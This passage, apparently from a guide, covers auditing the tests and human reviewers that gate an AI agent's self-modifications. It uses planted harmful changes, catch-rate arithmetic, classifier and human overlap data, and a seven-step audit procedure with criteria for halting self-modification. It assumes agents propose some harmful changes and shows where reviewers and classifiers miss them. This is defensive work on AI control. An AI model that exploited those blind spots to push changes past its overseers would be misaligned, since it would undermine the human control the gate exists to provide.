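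These figures assume that the planted changes are unrelated. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes what happens when they are related. Kwon planted defects in eight files and had several versions of an AI review system check each file three times. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 reviews and another in 14. If each version's 24 reviews were independent, luck would produce a gap that large only 1.7% of the time, which would normally count as significant.

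But there were only eight defects, and a version that found one once usually found it all three times, so the repeats added little information. Counted by file, the better version was ahead on five and tied on three. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so the result was no longer significant. Kwon concludes only that eight files were too few to show a difference, not that the versions were equally good. A new experiment would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the difference, and more repeats would not help.

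Kwon tested AI reviewers, but the same arithmetic applies to people. If an operator shows each of ten planted changes to three reviewers, and decisions on the same change have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 decisions provide only as much information as 15 independent ones. The result also depends heavily on which faults the operator plants. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of programmers who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

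Many operators will struggle to reach even 30 planted changes. If 3% of requests are planted, that takes about 1,000 requests, or 20 years for a gate that receives 50 a year. A small operator can instead mix planted changes with real past ones in a single announced session. The result will probably be too high, for the same reason the radiologists' results were better in the laboratory, but the operator will still learn something important if reviewers do badly.

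### How many harmful changes get through

A harmful change takes effect only if the tests miss it and the reviewer then misses it too. With *N* proposals, a base rate *b*, a catch rate *t* for the tests and a catch rate *r* for reviewers on the harmful changes that passed the tests, the expected number that get through is

*N* × *b* × (1 − *t*) × (1 − *r*).

If an agent proposes 500 changes, 4% of them harmful, and tests catch 70% of the harmful ones, six of the 20 harmful changes pass the tests. About 5.2 of those six get through if reviewers catch 13.6% of them, the rate for Anthropic's testers, and three get through if reviewers catch 50%.

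The gate also rejects good changes. Suppose the tests reject 5% of the 480 good ones. The reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful changes rejects 3% of the good changes that remain, and the stricter reviewer, who catches 50%, rejects 10%.

| | Harmful | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 480 |
| Passed the tests | 6 | 456 |
| Then approved by the reviewer who catches 13.6% | 5.2 | 442 |
| Then approved by the reviewer who catches 50% | 3 | 410 |

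Either reviewer has 462 changes to read, which takes 77 hours at ten minutes each. The weaker reviewer stops 0.8 harmful changes in that time, or one for every 94 hours, and the stronger one stops one for every 26 hours. Whether the review is worth the time depends on the harm it prevents. Twenty-six hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing the loss of a customer database, but a lot to spend preventing a badly formatted report.

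Improving the tests may be a better use of effort. If they caught 85% of harmful changes instead of 70%, only three would reach the reviewer, and even the weaker reviewer would let through just 2.6, assuming the reviewer's catch rate stayed the same.

The result is only as precise as its inputs. If the 50% comes from 15 catches out of 30, the number that get through could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.1, before allowing for uncertainty about the base rate and the tests. The result is also an average, and when it is three, there is still about a 5% chance that none get through, so a few months without incident are weak evidence that the gate works.

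### What a person adds after an automatic check

The reviewer's catch rate has to be measured on faulty changes that passed the tests. Reviewers are often good at catching obvious faults that the tests would stop anyway, so counting those catches would overstate how much the review prevents.

Anthropic's experiment allows a direct calculation, because people and an automatic classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

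| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only six (5%) of the 116 that the classifier missed. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If people had caught the commands the classifier missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have added about 17.

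Six is a small number, so the true rate for such commands could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. But the gap is still too wide to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and classifiers.

If the reviewer in the example caught 5% of harmful changes instead of 13.6%, they would let through 5.7 of the six and stop one harmful change in about 1,600 proposals.

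An auditor can make this mistake without noticing. Suppose the tests would stop 70 of 100 planted changes, and reviewers catch 60% of those 70 but only 20% of the 30 the tests would miss. If the auditor shows reviewers all 100, they catch 48, and the formula predicts that 3.1 of the six harmful changes get through, when the true figure is 4.8.

People sometimes do better than this after an automatic check. The programmers who fixed 39% of planted defects worked only on code that had passed its checks. They had several minutes for each function, could run the code themselves, and knew that the checks were basic. Anthropic's testers saw a single command in the middle of other work. Someone reviewing a self-modification with a good file of evidence is more like the programmers. If they also caught 39%, about 3.7 of the six would get through, but that is a guess until the operator measures it.

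### A procedure for an auditor

The auditor should not be one of the approvers, and needs access to the tests, the queue and the deployment records.

1. Before collecting any results, have the operator write down how many harmful changes per 500 proposals it can accept, separately for each kind of harm. For a change that could expose customer data, the answer may be close to zero.
2. Read the log. Count the proposals, approvals and rejections, and look for approvals too quick for anyone to have read the change.
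3. Take 100 approved changes at random and have somebody who did not approve them examine each one thoroughly. If two turn out to be harmful, the true share among approved changes is probably between 0.2% and 7%. Dividing the number of harmful changes that got through by the share that both the tests and the reviewers miss gives an estimate of how many the agent proposed. It will be too low if the second examination also misses some.
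4. Collect about 100 different harmful changes, based on past failures where possible, and run them through the tests. The share they stop is the tests' catch rate. If it is 70%, about 30 will pass.
5. Put those 30 into the normal queue, at about 3% of requests, together with some changes that have already worked well for months. Count how many of each kind the reviewers reject.
6. Calculate how many harmful changes get through and how many good ones the gate loses, with the range for each. Break the results down by kind of harm and by how many requests the reviewer had already handled that day.
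7. Submit a few harmful changes at the very start of the process, as a covert test of everything from the test gate to deployment. Block them at the last step.

The breakdown by workload shows whether to send reviewers fewer requests. Airports use planted images in the same way. A newsletter from the Swiss security research center CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners did worse after ten minutes when their workload was high. With 30 planted changes, only a large difference in catch rates is convincing. If reviewers catch 11 of 15 early in the day and 4 of 15 later, the operator should cut the number of requests, but a difference between 10 of 15 and 5 of 15 could easily be luck.

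Better tests are the remedy when reviewers miss a kind of harm even with plenty of time, or when they keep catching faults that a simple test could have caught. Suppose the operator's limit is two harmful changes per 500 proposals and the audit finds three. Tests that catch 90% of harmful changes would let only two reach the reviewers, who would stop one at their present catch rate. But harmful changes that pass stricter tests are likely to be harder to spot, so the auditor has to measure the reviewers' catch rate again, using planted changes that pass the new tests.

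Some results should stop the agent from changing itself until a repeat audit gives a better one:

- Reviewers reject planted changes no more often than good ones, and the tests alone do not keep the number of harmful changes within the limit.
- The upper end of the estimate is above the limit for a kind of harm that the operator cannot undo.
- A covert test reaches the final block although the reviewer rejected it, which means the gate does not control what takes effect.

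If reviewers do badly on only one kind of change, the operator can halt just that kind. For example, if they miss most planted changes to the agent's permissions but catch nearly all planted changes to its tools, the operator can freeze the permissions and let the agent keep improving its tools. But if a rejected change could have taken effect, the operator has to stop all self-modification, because the reviewers' decisions can't be relied on to control which changes take effect.
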